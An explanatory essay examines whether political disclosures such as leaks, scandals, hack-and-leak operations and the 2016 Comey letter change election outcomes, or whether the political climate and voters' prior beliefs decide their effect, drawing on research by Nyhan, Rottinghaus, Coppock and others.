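# Do leaks, scandals and fakes change political outcomes, or does the political climate decide?

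## What it means for a disclosure to change politics

Publishing damaging information about a politician sometimes ends their career, but not always. In August 1974 the White House released the transcript of a recording that, according to the Miller Center's *Smoking Gun*, proved President Richard Nixon had obstructed the FBI's investigation of the Watergate break-in. Nixon announced his resignation within days. In October 2016 *The Washington Post* published a 2005 recording in which Donald Trump boasted of forcing himself on women, and a month later he won the presidency. Some scholars and campaign professionals attribute such differences to what the evidence proved and how clearly. Others attribute them to the circumstances, such as how loyal the politician's voters were and what his colleagues stood to lose by defending him.

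A *disclosure* is the publication of damaging information about a politician or party, whether the information is true or false and whether or not anyone authorised its release. A *leak* is a disclosure of genuine private material without its owner's consent. The Nixon transcript was a disclosure but not a leak, because the White House released it. The Trump recording was a leak. A forged letter published in a newspaper is a disclosure but not a leak, because the letter isn't genuine. An *information campaign* is an organised, repeated effort to change opinion through messages, true or false. A single leak is not a campaign, though it may supply material for one.

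The *political climate* is the conditions in which a disclosure appears: party loyalties, what people already believed, the national mood, competing news and the interests of the elites who would have to act. Party loyalty shifts slowly, while the national mood can turn within a couple of years. Sides, Tausanovitch and Vavreck (2022), in *The Bitter End*, argue that American presidential elections have become "calcified", with less chance of a big swing to either party. Their main example is 2020, when Republicans stayed loyal to Trump through his many scandals, a recession and a pandemic. Since a recession is part of the national mood, the example suggests that party loyalty withstood a bad mood about as well as it withstood scandal. The mood can still change, however. Stanton (2026), in *Troy Jackson beats Susan Collins, ousting Maine GOP veteran*, reported that a "blue wave" carried Democrats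 through the US midterm elections six years later.

"Changing politics" is just as loose a phrase. A disclosure may change what people believe about a politician, how much they approve of him, how they vote, who wins the election, or who stays in office, and it can do any one of these without the others. In the Senate race that Stanton covered, disclosures had a large effect on one candidate's career, but his party still gained the seat. Graham Platner, a Democrat, won his party's nomination despite disclosures about a tattoo resembling a Nazi SS emblem and about his old Reddit posts. He then faced sexual assault allegations, denied wrongdoing and withdrew. The party replaced him with Troy Jackson, who beat the longtime Republican incumbent, Susan Collins.

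Commentators report votes in two ways. A candidate's *share* is his or her percentage of the vote, and the *margin* is the gap between two candidates' shares. In a Marist University poll in late October, Jackson led Collins by 49 percent to 47, a margin of two points. If one voter in every hundred had moved from Jackson to Collins, the two would have been level at 48. Each point of share that passes from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two points, so the effect of a scandal that moves votes this way looks twice as large in margin as in share.

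### The two positions

On one view, strong evidence changes opinions and events, so clear proof of serious wrongdoing, once people have seen it, will lose a politician support even among those who would rather not believe it. Rottinghaus (2023), in *Do Scandals Matter?*, gathers the research behind this view. For example, congressional investigations lower presidents' approval ratings, and members of Congress investigated for campaign-finance violations do worse at the next election. People who hold this view can still accept that many disclosures have no effect because they are weak, trivial or reach hardly anyone.

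The rival view is that evidence has an effect only where the political climate already favours it. Brandon Rottinghaus, the University of Houston political scientist who reviewed both literatures, leans towards this view. In *Voters shrug off scandals, paying a price in lost trust* (2026), he draws on a dataset of more than 800 scandals involving presidents, governors and members of Congress, and reports that politicians in recent decades have survived them for longer and with fewer consequences. He mainly blames partisanship, because voters want misdeeds punished when the other side commits them but excuse those of their own side. He does not credit Trump with the change, and told the reporter in WAMC's *What does it mean if political scandals matter less?* (2026) that Trump "was just living in a world where that was true".

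The survival figures are good evidence that something has changed, but it is less clear what. A politician's survival depends partly on whether he chooses to resign. In 2019 Governor Ralph Northam of Virginia refused calls to resign over a racist photograph from his medical school yearbook, and he stayed in office. Kyle Kondik, an analyst at the University of Virginia, says in UVA Today's *Q&A* that Northam would probably have resigned had the story come out ten years earlier. Voters would not have decided the outcome in either case. Longer survival might therefore reflect bolder politicians as much as more forgiving voters (though politicians may be bolder because they expect forgiveness). The pattern is also not uniform. Rottinghaus's 2023 article found that White House officials under Trump did not survive scandals at higher rates than their predecessors. In April 2026, with partisanship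 as strong as ever, two members of Congress from opposite parties, Eric Swalwell and Tony Gonzales, resigned over allegations about their conduct.

Much of the quarrel comes from a phrase, "the climate matters more", that has two meanings. It may mean that the climate is a *filter*, which alters the effect of the evidence. The same tape of the same bribe would cost a politician six points of share, say, in a district that already distrusts him, and nothing at all in a district that loves his party. Or it may mean that the climate is a *separate cause* that is simply larger. The tape would cost three points everywhere, but a national swing of eight points would swamp it. In symbols, let *E* be the strength of the evidence and *C* how far the climate favours the politician. If the climate is only a separate cause, the change in the politician's vote is

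−*aE* + *bC*,

where *a* is the same number in every climate. If the climate is also a filter, *a* itself depends on *C*, and in a friendly enough climate it falls to zero.

If the climate only adds and subtracts, every solid disclosure does some damage, which may be enough to decide a close race. If it filters, even a solid disclosure can have no effect. Each view has respectable evidence behind it. *Scandal Potential* (Nyhan, 2021) describes filtering in the news. When the environment is bad for a president, scandals may erupt on thin evidence, and when it is good, even well-supported allegations can languish. The exception is evidence so compelling that it causes a scandal in any context. *Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2022) reports randomised trials in which information moved partisans of both sides in the same direction and by roughly the same amount. One would expect this if party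 loyalty shaped people's starting opinions but did not filter what they learned. But these trials mostly concern policy questions, and loyalty to a particular politician may be more stubborn than an opinion about policy.

The two meanings are nearly impossible to tell apart from wins and losses alone. If a scandal lowers any candidate's vote share by exactly three points, a candidate heading for 58 percent gets 55 and keeps the seat, while one heading for 52 gets 49 and loses it. The safe seat seems to have protected the first candidate, although the scandal did the same damage to both. *Surviving Political Scandals*, an article in *Social Science Quarterly*, finds that politicians in safe seats and favourable environments are more likely to survive and those with severe scandals are less likely to, which fits either meaning. Comparisons between countries are just as hard to interpret. Kondik's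 interviewer at UVA Today notes that European figures with ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein lost their positions while Trump kept his. But the ties, the evidence for them and the rules for removal differed from person to person.

Nixon took both positions in a 1983 interview. He called the tape "the final nail in the coffin", although "you don't need another nail if you're already in the coffin", as quoted by Christopher Klein in an article for History.com.

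### From release to removal

One way to make the dispute more tractable is to ask where, between the publication of a document and the fall of a politician, the political climate can affect the outcome. *The Electoral Consequences of Corruption* (De Vries and Solaz, 2017), a research review, divides the voter's part into three steps: people acquire the information, decide whom to blame, and act on it. If any step fails, a corrupt politician may go unpunished. A summary from George Washington University (2026) describes nearly the same chain (voters must learn of the misconduct, agree that it matters and see it as disqualifying) and adds that every link has weakened. Including what happens before and after the voter's part gives six stages: release, coverage, belief, judgment, vote and elite response.

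The need for release is easy to overlook because people don't see the material that never comes out. The Trump recording did him no harm for eleven years because nobody had published it. After release, news organisations have to take the story up, and people have to come across it. Rottinghaus reports that a typical scandal in the House of Representatives used to produce 70 or more stories in the district's largest newspaper and now averages around 23. Readers also choose what to read, and many voters never look at the evidence. *Red Pill or Blue Pill?*, an experiment in Spain designed around how people select political information, concluded that this selection can explain why corruption scandals have such limited consequences.

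People who look at a disclosure must also believe it. Reports that Gonzales, a Texas Republican, had had an affair with a member of his staff circulated for months while he denied them. Then text messages emerged close to his primary, and he admitted the affair. Kondik's rule of thumb is that video, or anything else a broadcaster can show on screen, tends to do more damage. He also stresses that this case was much graver than ordinary adultery, so the messages may not explain all of the damage. Voters who believe the facts may still think the conduct trivial, forgivable, or no worse than the opponent's. Even those who think it disgraceful may vote for the candidate to keep the other party from winning the seat.

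A little arithmetic shows how quickly the effect can drain away. The figures are invented, but none is extreme. Suppose 60 percent of a candidate's supporters hear of a disclosure, half of those believe it, half of the believers think it serious, and a third of that group abandon the candidate. Then

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percent of the candidate's supporters. For a candidate on 50 percent of the vote that is a loss of 2.5 points of share, or five points of margin if all the defectors go to the opponent. Halving any one of the fractions halves the loss, and a zero anywhere wipes it out. This is how a disclosure can convince a great many people and still barely show in the result.

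Elite response means what party leaders, legislators and others with the power to remove a politician decide to do. It is last on the list but can come before voters have their say, as when Nixon resigned without an election. The evidence is only one of the things elites weigh. Eben Burnham-Snyder, a former Democratic congressional aide, told WAMC's reporter that his party had come to believe enforcing its norms would hurt it more than winning with a flawed candidate. He was explaining why Democratic senators had said so little about Platner, who later left the race anyway.

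### The missing counterfactual

Measuring what a disclosure did would require holding the same election twice, once with it and once without. Most arguments about scandals cannot be settled because nobody can observe the election that did not happen (the *counterfactual*). A survey-based study estimated that Trump's support fell by about 2 percent on average after the release of the Access Hollywood tape, a 2005 recording of him. Jill Greenlee, who co-wrote the study, suggests in Brandeis University's *How the Access Hollywood tape affected the 2016 election* that without the tape Trump might have lost the popular vote by less, or not lost it at all. Her suggestion is reasonable, but nobody can confirm it.

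A recent example is the November 2026 Senate race in Texas, where the Republican candidate was Ken Paxton, who had been through years of criminal investigations and an impeachment by the state House of Representatives. Birenbaum and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas Republicans point fingers after Democratic midterm sweep*, reported that Democrats swept the state and Republicans blamed Trump, Paxton and one another. Paxton's record could have hurt the party, or the national mood could have been enough to beat any Republican. Comparing Paxton's vote with that of other Republicans on the ballot helps only partly, because if his troubles kept some Republicans at home, they hurt the rest of the ticket too, and the comparison will understate the damage.

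Disclosures also tend to hit politicians who are already vulnerable. Opponents dig hardest where they think they can win, and Nyhan finds that media scandals are more likely when the opposing party's supporters already dislike the president. A researcher who only compares politicians hit by scandal with those who were not will therefore attribute to the scandals votes that the politicians would have lost anyway because of the political climate.

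Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives the information. In a *field experiment*, researchers inform randomly chosen real voters, by leaflet or text message for example, and then measure real behaviour or election results. In a *survey experiment*, they show the information to randomly chosen respondents and ask how they would vote or feel. Incerti (2020), in *Corruption Information and Vote Share*, pooled experiments of both kinds and found that information about corruption lowered candidates' vote share by about 32 percentage points in surveys and zero in the field. Incerti is wary of both estimates. Survey respondents want to look upright and lose nothing by turning against a hypothetical politician, while the messages in field experiments are often weak and some people never receive or read them. In terms of the six stages, a survey experiment skips the coverage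 stage and replaces the real vote with a hypothetical one.

Neither kind of experiment measures how elites respond. Researchers can't randomly assign incriminating disclosures to presidents and compare how many lose office, so anyone studying resignations has to work from historical cases, without being able to observe what would have happened in each case had there been no disclosure.

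## How a disclosure becomes a scandal

Between October 1993 and June 1994, *The Washington Post* ran almost 200 news reports on Whitewater, an old land investment of Bill and Hillary Clinton's in Arkansas, before its reporters started calling it a scandal. Nyhan uses this example to illustrate what he calls a *media scandal*, a controversy that mainstream reporters openly treat as a scandal. He argues that reporters take their cue from the politicians they cover, so they use the word when a good part of Washington has come to believe that somebody did wrong, whether or not anybody did.

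Nyhan thinks a disclosure becomes a scandal only if both the political opposition and the press pursue it. Reporters who pursue a president without the opposition look biased and run short of people to quote, and the opposition's accusations reach hardly anyone without press coverage. He cites an account according to which the story of George W. Bush's links to Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, faded because Democrats did not keep campaigning on it. In a blog post, he also discusses Fast and Furious, an operation in which federal agents let suspected traffickers buy guns. Republicans attacked the Obama administration over it but could not turn it into a scandal without sustained critical coverage in the mainstream press.

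### Hostile opponents and slow news weeks

Nyhan tested the idea on the *Post*'s front pages from 1977 to 2008. He dated each scandal involving the president or the executive branch to the week when a front-page article first called it a scandal, in the reporter's own voice or in the headline. He found 28 in 1,670 weeks, or roughly one every fourteen months. He then tested whether two features of the political climate predicted when scandals began. One was the president's approval rating among the other party's supporters a month earlier. The other was how crowded the news was, which he measured by the average length of the first three items on the television networks' evening news, because broadcasters spend longer on big stories.

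The measure of crowding is flawed because scandals can themselves crowd the news. A large scandal fills the evening news, and a president in trouble may go abroad to change the subject. In the raw figures, crowded weeks had slightly more new scandals. Nyhan therefore isolated the crowding that came from events unrelated to presidential conduct, such as hurricanes, plane crashes, mass shootings and celebrity deaths. Measured this way, crowded news made a new scandal less likely, and none of the 28 scandals began in a week with such an event.

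To show the size of the effects, Nyhan changed one condition at a time in his model for particular weeks. At the end of September 2003, the Justice Department announced an investigation into who had leaked the name of Valerie Plame, a CIA officer. Only 16 percent of Democrats approved of Bush that month, and the model put the chance of a new scandal at 52 percent. With Democratic approval at 80 percent, its peak after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the chance would have been 11 percent. To test the effect of competing news, Nyhan used a slow news week in March 1992, when the *Post* first described a controversy over US-backed loans to Iraq as a scandal. Adding as much competing news as followed the death of Princess Diana would have lowered the chance from 10.5 percent to 3.6 percent.

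The 52 percent should not be taken literally, since new scandals appeared in fewer than one week in fifty and the figure depends on an assumed baseline risk for Bush. The relative change is more reliable. Nyhan estimates that the same rise in approval divides the odds of a scandal by more than eight, which would cut a 2 percent risk in an ordinary week to about a quarter of 1 percent. Approval among the president's own party, or among the public as a whole, did not reliably predict new scandals. That fits the idea that opposition politicians and reporters respond to the opposition's voters.

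Nyhan's results show that the political climate affects when scandals start. He compared weeks rather than allegations, because nobody can list all the allegations that politicians might have made but didn't. He also had no measure of the strength of the evidence, so his results can't show how much more likely a well-documented charge is to become a scandal than a flimsy one made in the same week, or whether climate matters more than evidence.

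He later applied the point about crowding to Donald Trump, whose controversies arrived so fast in early 2017 that each pushed the last one out of the news. "Scandals need time and space to develop," he wrote (Political Wire, *Trump Shows How to Smother a Scandal*, 2017). The extension is plausible, but his data don't test it because he had deliberately excluded crowding caused by presidents themselves.

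### When to release

Someone holding damaging material also has to decide when to use it. *When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) models that decision mathematically. In the model, a candidate's opponent may obtain a damaging story at a random time before an election. The opponent knows whether the story is *real*, meaning scrutiny will tend to confirm it, or *fake*, meaning scrutiny will tend to clear the candidate. (A fake story in this sense need not involve a forgery.) The opponent can publish at once, wait, or never publish. Reporters and rivals start checking the story once it is published, and the opponent wants voters to believe it on election day.

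In the simplest version of the model a fake story can be debunked but a real one can never be proved. Let *μ* be the probability that voters give the story when it comes out, *d* the number of weeks left, and *λ* the rate at which checking exposes fakes. A fake then survives until the election with probability e^(−*λd*), and voters who have seen no debunking by then believe the story with probability

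*μ* / (*μ* + (1 − *μ*) e^(−*λd*)).

Suppose *λ* is 0.2 and voters initially give a story a 50 percent chance of being true (both figures are invented). A fake released with ten weeks to go has only a 14 percent chance of surviving, but voters will give any story that survives an 88 percent chance of being true. With one week to go, a fake has an 82 percent chance of surviving, but voters will give a surviving story only a 55 percent chance of being true because so little checking has happened. An opponent with a real story therefore does better to release it early, when voters will be more likely to believe it. An opponent with a fake has to multiply belief by the chance of surviving, which gives 0.14 × 0.88 ≈ 0.12 early and 0.82 × 0.55 ≈ 0.45 late, and so does much better to wait.

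But voters can work this out too. If everyone with a fake waits, voters will trust late stories less, until waiting no longer gives an advantage. With these numbers, voters would have to start by giving a story published a week before the vote about a 12 percent chance of being real, instead of 50 percent. Their trust never reaches zero, because some real stories do surface in the final week. This distrust hurts anyone who finds a real story late, because voters treat even good evidence much like the fakes that come out at the same time.

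Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction on Nyhan's data, using 15 scandals from the first terms of five presidents who ran for re-election. They classed a scandal as real if later evidence confirmed wrongdoing by the president or people close to him, and as fake if the people involved were cleared or won a libel case. Most fake scandals broke in the last three months before the election, while real ones were scattered across the term. The difference narrowly misses the usual standards of statistical significance over whole terms (*p* = 0.114) but is clear among the ten scandals of the final 60 weeks (*p* = 0.003). That sample is small, and the result depends on how the researchers classified the scandals.

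The model is also in slight tension with Nyhan's main finding. In the model, opponents are most likely to try a fake against a candidate whom voters trust, because if voters already distrust the candidate, a debunked story would lose them that advantage. Yet Nyhan found more scandals when the opposition's supporters disliked the president. Gratton and colleagues suggest that presidents with low approval may have more real scandals, or that hostile voters take longer to recognise a fake, but fifteen cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

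### Who makes the accusation

Dziuda and Howell (2021), in *Political Scandal*, focus on which party makes the charge. In their model, a politician belongs to one of two parties, and both parties know something about her conduct that voters don't. The opposing party can accuse her, truthfully or not, and her own party can back the accusation or deny it. Voters see only what the parties do, and then decide whether they want her out of office. Each party cares about whether she stays in office, but also about its reputation for putting honest conduct ahead of party interest.

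As parties polarise, the opposing party gains more from removing a politician and her own party loses more, so both care less about their reputations. The opposing party starts making accusations it would once have held back, including baseless ones, and her own party denies charges it knows to be true.

As politics polarises, accusations can become both more common and less informative. Suppose 20 of 100 politicians are guilty of something. In a mildly polarised system, the other side accuses 12 of the guilty and 4 of the innocent, so 75% of accusations are true. In a bitterly polarised system, it accuses 18 of the guilty and 40 of the innocent. More of the guilty are accused, but only 31% of accusations are true, so a voter learns much less from hearing one.

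Several odd results follow, according to a research brief from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI). When one party accuses a politician and the other denies the accusation, voters conclude that both parties are acting from self-interest, and both parties' reputations suffer. The politician herself may lose little, and if voters already thought poorly of her, a vehement denial from her own party can even raise her support. A politician who expects her party to defend her whatever she does also has less reason to behave well. And a state with many scandals does not necessarily have more misconduct than a state with few.

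Dziuda and Howell offer a theory but do not test it. Rottinghaus reports a fall in the number of local newspaper stories per House scandal, which would fit the theory if editors have grown tired of partisan charges, but local newspapers have also lost a great many reporters. The theory is still useful for judging accusations. In a polarised country, an accusation is weak evidence if it comes only from the other party and strong evidence if the politician's own party endorses it, because her party had good reason to keep quiet.

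### Stolen files in three elections

In a *hack-and-leak operation*, hackers steal private files and publish them to do political damage. The hackers can keep their distance from both parties, so voters may not discount the material as they would a rival's accusation, but the hackers still need somebody to publicise it.

According to a 2018 US indictment, Russian military intelligence officers stole emails in 2016 from the Democratic National Committee and from John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents, released the committee's emails on 22 July, three days before the party's convention. They showed staff disparaging Clinton's rival Bernie Sanders, and within two days the committee's chair, Debbie Wasserman Schultz, announced that she would resign. On 7 October, less than an hour after the *Post* released the recording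 of Trump, WikiLeaks began publishing Podesta's emails. It kept adding batches until the election, so the emails could stay in the news even if other stories crowded out one batch, as they nearly did the first. Trump quoted the emails at rallies, and reporters searched them for stories.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many votes the leaked emails cost Clinton. Their release went on for a month, which makes it hard to compare polls from before and after, and voters were hearing about Trump's recording over the same weeks. The case for an effect is indirect. The emails kept unflattering stories about Clinton in circulation, and voters could easily confuse them with the FBI's inquiry into her private email server. Wasserman Schultz's resignation is much easier to attribute to leaked emails, because they embarrassed her in front of delegates she was about to face.

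On the evening of Friday 5 May 2017, less than two days before the runoff of the French presidential election, anonymous users posted about nine gigabytes of files from Emmanuel Macron's campaign online. French law bans campaigning from midnight on the Friday before the vote until the polls close, and just before midnight the campaign announced that the thieves had mixed forgeries with genuine documents. The commission overseeing the election asked news organisations not to publish the contents. *Le Monde* and most other large outlets held off, and Macron won with 66 percent of the vote.

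The theft can't have come close to changing the result, because Macron had led by more than 20 points. The episode does show that stories need time to spread, which the model of Gratton and colleagues leaves out by assuming that a story reaches every voter the moment it comes out. By waiting until the last evening, the leakers escaped scrutiny, but they also left reporters no time to find anything and Macron's opponents no legal way to campaign on the leak.

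In 2024 the hackers left far more time before the election. From July someone using the name "Robert" offered *Politico*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* internal documents from Trump's campaign, including a 271-page file on the weaknesses of his running mate, JD Vance. US authorities blamed Iran. The news organisations reported the theft but declined to publish the files. US intelligence agencies said the hackers also sent excerpts to people connected with Joe Biden's campaign, and that there was no sign anyone replied. In late September the journalist Ken Klippenstein published the Vance file himself, but it still attracted little attention.

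The harm that stolen files do depends on their contents as well as on editors' decisions. The 2016 emails documented a real quarrel inside the Democratic Party, while the Vance file drew largely on things he had said in public, and editors gave its lack of news as one reason for not publishing it. Klippenstein's experience suggests they were right about that, although any story that the large outlets ignore will struggle to spread.

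### The FBI director's letter

The most disputed late disclosure of recent times was an official letter, not a leak. On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the election, the FBI's director, James Comey, wrote to congressional leaders that the bureau had found more emails that might bear on the investigation of Clinton's private server, but could not yet tell whether they were significant. The New York Review of Books pointed out that agents had not read the emails and didn't obtain the search warrant they needed until two days later. Trump's campaign at once used the letter to support its claim that the affair was "worse than Watergate", according to an article posted by SMU (2016), a university in Dallas. Two days before the election, Comey announced that the emails had changed nothing. By then more than 40 million people had voted, according to The Week's *Did FBI Director James Comey tip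 the race to Donald Trump?*

If voters reason as Gratton and colleagues suppose, they would have discounted a charge from Trump made so late. But Comey was not on Trump's side, and months earlier he had made clear that he would not seek to prosecute Clinton. His letter left as little time for scrutiny as any last-minute accusation, but voters had less reason to distrust him. The letter may have changed votes without any proof of wrongdoing.

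In *The Comey effect*, the neuroscientist and poll analyst Wang (2016) estimated that the margin swung four points towards Trump when the Comey letter came out, and that about half of the swing lasted. FiveThirtyEight, a polling site, estimated that Clinton's lead fell by about three points. Its founder, Nate Silver, concluded that she would "almost certainly" have won without the letter, Mediaite reported.

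Sceptics think Clinton's lead was already shrinking before Comey's letter. In a 2017 article for *The New York Times*, *A 2016 Review*, Nate Cohn looked at 16 national polls that began on or after 23 October and finished before the letter. None showed Clinton with a six-point lead, although the polls published by 28 October had made that look like a reasonable estimate. Polls come out days after their interviews, so comparing those published before and after the letter attributes some of the earlier decline to Comey. Weinschenk and Panagopoulos, in *Did Comey give Trump the presidency?*, also concluded that he had not decided the election.

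*An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017) is a report by a committee of the American pollsters' professional association. The committee called the evidence that the Comey letter had a meaningful effect "mixed at best". It thought the letter might have immediately cost Clinton about two points, but it also found that she recovered in the last days of the campaign. Her decline may have begun as early as 22 October, before the letter was released, according to WGBH's *Pollsters Find At Best Mixed Evidence Comey Letter Swayed Election* (2017).

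Much of this disagreement depends on whether Clinton's lead fell just after Comey's letter or a few days earlier. On 24 October the government had announced a steep rise in health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health law. The biostatistician Irizarry (2017), in *Data on the Comey Effect*, found little sign that the letter mattered and thought the premium announcement, if anything, had done more. Wang had already argued against that explanation in December 2016, saying that opinion did not move for days after the announcement. His chart shows this delay only because he shifted the whole line three days to the right. He did so because a poll taken over several days counts towards every date it covers, including dates before an event that affected its results. In his first version, Clinton's lead had dropped before Comey wrote. The correction is reasonable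 in principle, but Wang himself called it "a bit of a kludge", and without it the drop falls close to the premium announcement. He also objects, rightly, that other analysts average polls over long periods, which makes a sudden change look gradual.

Polls taken after people voted don't settle the question either. Kennedy and colleagues found that about 13 percent of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week. In Wisconsin these voters favoured Trump by nearly 30 points, which added almost four points to his margin there (0.13 × 30 ≈ 3.9). The letter may have persuaded some of them. Others were probably Republicans who disliked Trump but returned to their party at the end, as Wang also believed, and they might have done so without the letter.

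Trump owed his victory to Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which he won by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million. A lasting effect of less than one point on the margin in each state would have been enough to decide the presidency. That is much smaller than the average error in state polls that year, which missed the margin by five points.

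## How prior beliefs change what evidence proves to a voter

A *prior belief* is how likely a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence. A voter who has long thought a governor was crooked needs much less evidence to believe he took a bribe than a voter who has admired him for twenty years. Researchers disagree about whether this difference is a sensible use of what people already know or a way of avoiding unwelcome facts.

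### One recording, four voters

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the belief a person should hold after seeing new evidence. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 75 percent chance is odds of 3. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where "posterior" means "after the evidence". The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false.

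Suppose a recording comes out in which the governor seems to accept a bribe. The chance that such a recording would appear was 0.8 if he is guilty and 0.1 if he is innocent, because somebody might have edited a harmless conversation. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so everyone who accepts these figures should multiply their odds of his guilt by eight.

| Voter | Chance of guilt before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of guilt after |
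|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalist | 5% | 0.05 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Mild supporter | 25% | 0.33 | 2.7 | 73% |
| Opponent | 60% | 1.5 | 12 | 92% |
| Cynic | 95% | 19 | 152 | 99% |

The loyalist and the opponent both moved towards believing the governor guilty, but they still disagree. The loyalist shifted a long way but still thinks the governor is probably innocent. The gap between them grew from 55 percentage points to about 63, so a pollster who looked only at the gap would conclude that the recording had divided people further. The mild supporter moved most. The cynic hardly moved because he was already almost sure of the governor's guilt, which is one reason why a politician with a terrible reputation may lose little from further proof.

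A second recording as strong as the first would raise the loyalist's estimate from 30 percent to 77 percent, but only if it were independent of the first. Ten newspaper reports of the same tape count as one piece of evidence.

People can also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A loyalist who thinks the governor's enemies would have produced a recording even if he were innocent might put the chance of one appearing at 0.8 if he is guilty and 0.7 if he is not. The ratio is then about 1.1, and the loyalist's belief that the governor is guilty rises from 5 percent to less than 6. The political climate can therefore affect belief through what voters already thought of the politician and through how much they trust the people who produce the evidence.

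### Motivated reasoning

According to the theory of *motivated reasoning*, people judge evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion, often without realising it. If so, the loyalist starts from a low prior and also gives the recording less weight because it hurts his side.

In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) tested the theory in two experiments on 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University. Each student dealt with gun control in one half of the session and affirmative action in the other. In the first half, students chose eight of sixteen arguments to read, knowing only which group had supplied each one, such as the National Rifle Association or Citizens Against Handguns. In the second half, they all rated eight arguments, four on each side. Taber and Lodge told them to be even-handed and set their feelings aside.

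The students mostly failed to do so. They rated arguments for their own side as stronger and spent slightly longer on the ones they disliked. When asked to list their thoughts in the second experiment, they mainly found fault with the arguments they disliked. Students who knew a lot about politics were generally more biased than those who knew little. When students could choose what to read, the best-informed third took 70 to 75 percent of their arguments from groups they agreed with.

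Taber and Lodge also reported that attitudes *polarised*, with people on both sides becoming more extreme. Among the best-informed students who rated the affirmative action arguments, positions were on average 27 percent more extreme at the end than at the start. If people treat disclosures in the same way, a damaging story could increase support for a politician among the supporters who follow the news most closely. But people may treat disclosures differently, because policy arguments depend partly on values, while whether a governor took a bribe is a question of fact.

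Coppock accepts that people rate unwelcome evidence harshly, criticise it more and avoid it when they can. But he denies that this demonstrates motivated reasoning, because someone following Bayes' rule would do the same. He imagines climate sceptics who think that only 5 percent of studies are good, and that a good study has a 1 percent chance of finding that climate change is real, while a bad one has a 95 percent chance. When they read a study with that finding, they should put the chance that it is a good one at less than a tenth of 1 percent. If the study instead found that climate change is a hoax, they should put that chance at 51 percent. They are reasoning correctly from badly mistaken beliefs about the climate. By the same reasoning, a loyalist who is sure that a governor is honest will suspect an incriminating recording.

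Coppock rejects the finding of polarisation altogether. Students in the reading task chose their own arguments, mostly ones that supported their side, so they may have moved towards what they read. This is a good objection to the first half of the session, but in the second half students had to read both sides, and Taber and Lodge still found polarisation. There Coppock has to rely on the experiments' lack of a control group. Students answered the same questions twice, and answering them the first time may have been enough to sharpen their views.

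### Do people move in parallel?

Coppock's evidence comes from 23 survey experiments. In one, he and two colleagues showed some participants a newspaper article by Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, calling for a 14.5 percent flat income tax. They ran the experiment on about 1,000 Americans recruited online, and again on policy professionals in Washington. Democrats liked the idea much less than Republicans did, but readers in both parties moved towards Paul's position by between half a point and one point on a seven-point scale. Across all the experiments, the typical effect was about five percentage points, and a third to a half of it remained after ten days. None of the experiments showed a *backlash*, in which information pushes one group the opposite way.

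Presidential approval is closer to the subject of scandal, and there too the parties often move together. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, approval of George W. Bush rose from 30 percent to 81 among Democrats and from 88 to 98 among Republicans. The rise in percentage points was five times as large among Democrats, but Republican approval could have risen by at most 12 points. Measured in odds, approval rose about tenfold among Democrats and sevenfold among Republicans. Polls like these can't establish what people were responding to, so Coppock relies on experiments.

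Coppock's experiments study only information, not *group cues*, which tell people what their own side or the other side thinks. This omission matters a great deal for disclosures. In Coppock, Mutz and colleagues' *Conversation Among Critics* (2023), a discussion of his book by five political scientists, John Sides asked how often people meet political information without such cues. In a scandal they almost never do, since the accused has a party and so, usually, does the accuser. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. Information*, compared the two kinds of message during the COVID-19 pandemic and reported evidence of both backlash and parallel persuasion.

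The critics also doubted that the absence of backlash counts against motivated reasoning. Andrew Little, who builds mathematical models of motivated reasoning, said it would usually weaken the effect of information and seldom reverse it. Jamie Druckman added that Coppock had neither measured people's motives nor tried to change them. I find these objections limited but persuasive. If a loyalist moves two points and an opponent moves six, both have moved in the same direction, but the loyalist may still be protecting his side.

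### Why disagreement doesn't settle the matter

Bayesian updating and motivated reasoning can both explain why voters who see the same evidence still disagree. In the recording example, people who followed Bayes' rule exactly ended up further apart in percentage points. If they also hold different likelihood ratios, the rule permits any movement, including movement in opposite directions. Coppock gives the example of a conspiracy theorist who takes film of the Moon rockets as further proof that NASA faked the landings, reasoning that NASA would broadcast such film to sell the lie. Motivated reasoning can also explain any result, because the theory allows people to want an accurate answer as well as a welcome one, and some mixture of the two will fit.

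The political scientist Larry Bartels argued that people with different priors who interpret evidence in the same way should eventually agree, so partisans who never converge are probably biased. John Bullock replied that this holds only if the truth is fixed, and the merits of a political party may change from year to year. This test ought to work better for scandals, because whether a governor took a bribe five years ago does not change. But it also requires both sides to see the same evidence, and supporters of different parties often follow different news.

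A more direct test would first ask voters how likely a piece of evidence would be if a politician were guilty, and how likely it would be if he were innocent. Researchers could then reveal his party and see whether voters changed their estimates. The result would still be open to dispute, since a voter might sincerely believe that his own side is framed more often. The test would also need people who care about the outcome. *The Fairest Test*, a newsletter article by a researcher who works with Patrick Liu, argues that showing everyone the same argument mixes people who have a position to defend with people who have none. The language model GPT-3 made it practical to write a separate argument for each participant.

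The two accounts do differ about what should happen as evidence accumulates. Enough independent evidence will persuade a loyalist who merely has a low prior, but it might never persuade one who is determined to reach a particular conclusion.

### When supporters give way

In *The Affective Tipping Point*, Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson (2010) tested how much bad news about a candidate supporters would tolerate. They recruited 207 people in eastern Iowa for a mock presidential primary and analysed the results for 189. Each participant chose among four invented candidates from their own party. For 25 minutes, headlines appeared and disappeared on a screen, and participants clicked on the ones they wanted to read. About seven minutes in, they rated the candidates from 0 to 100.

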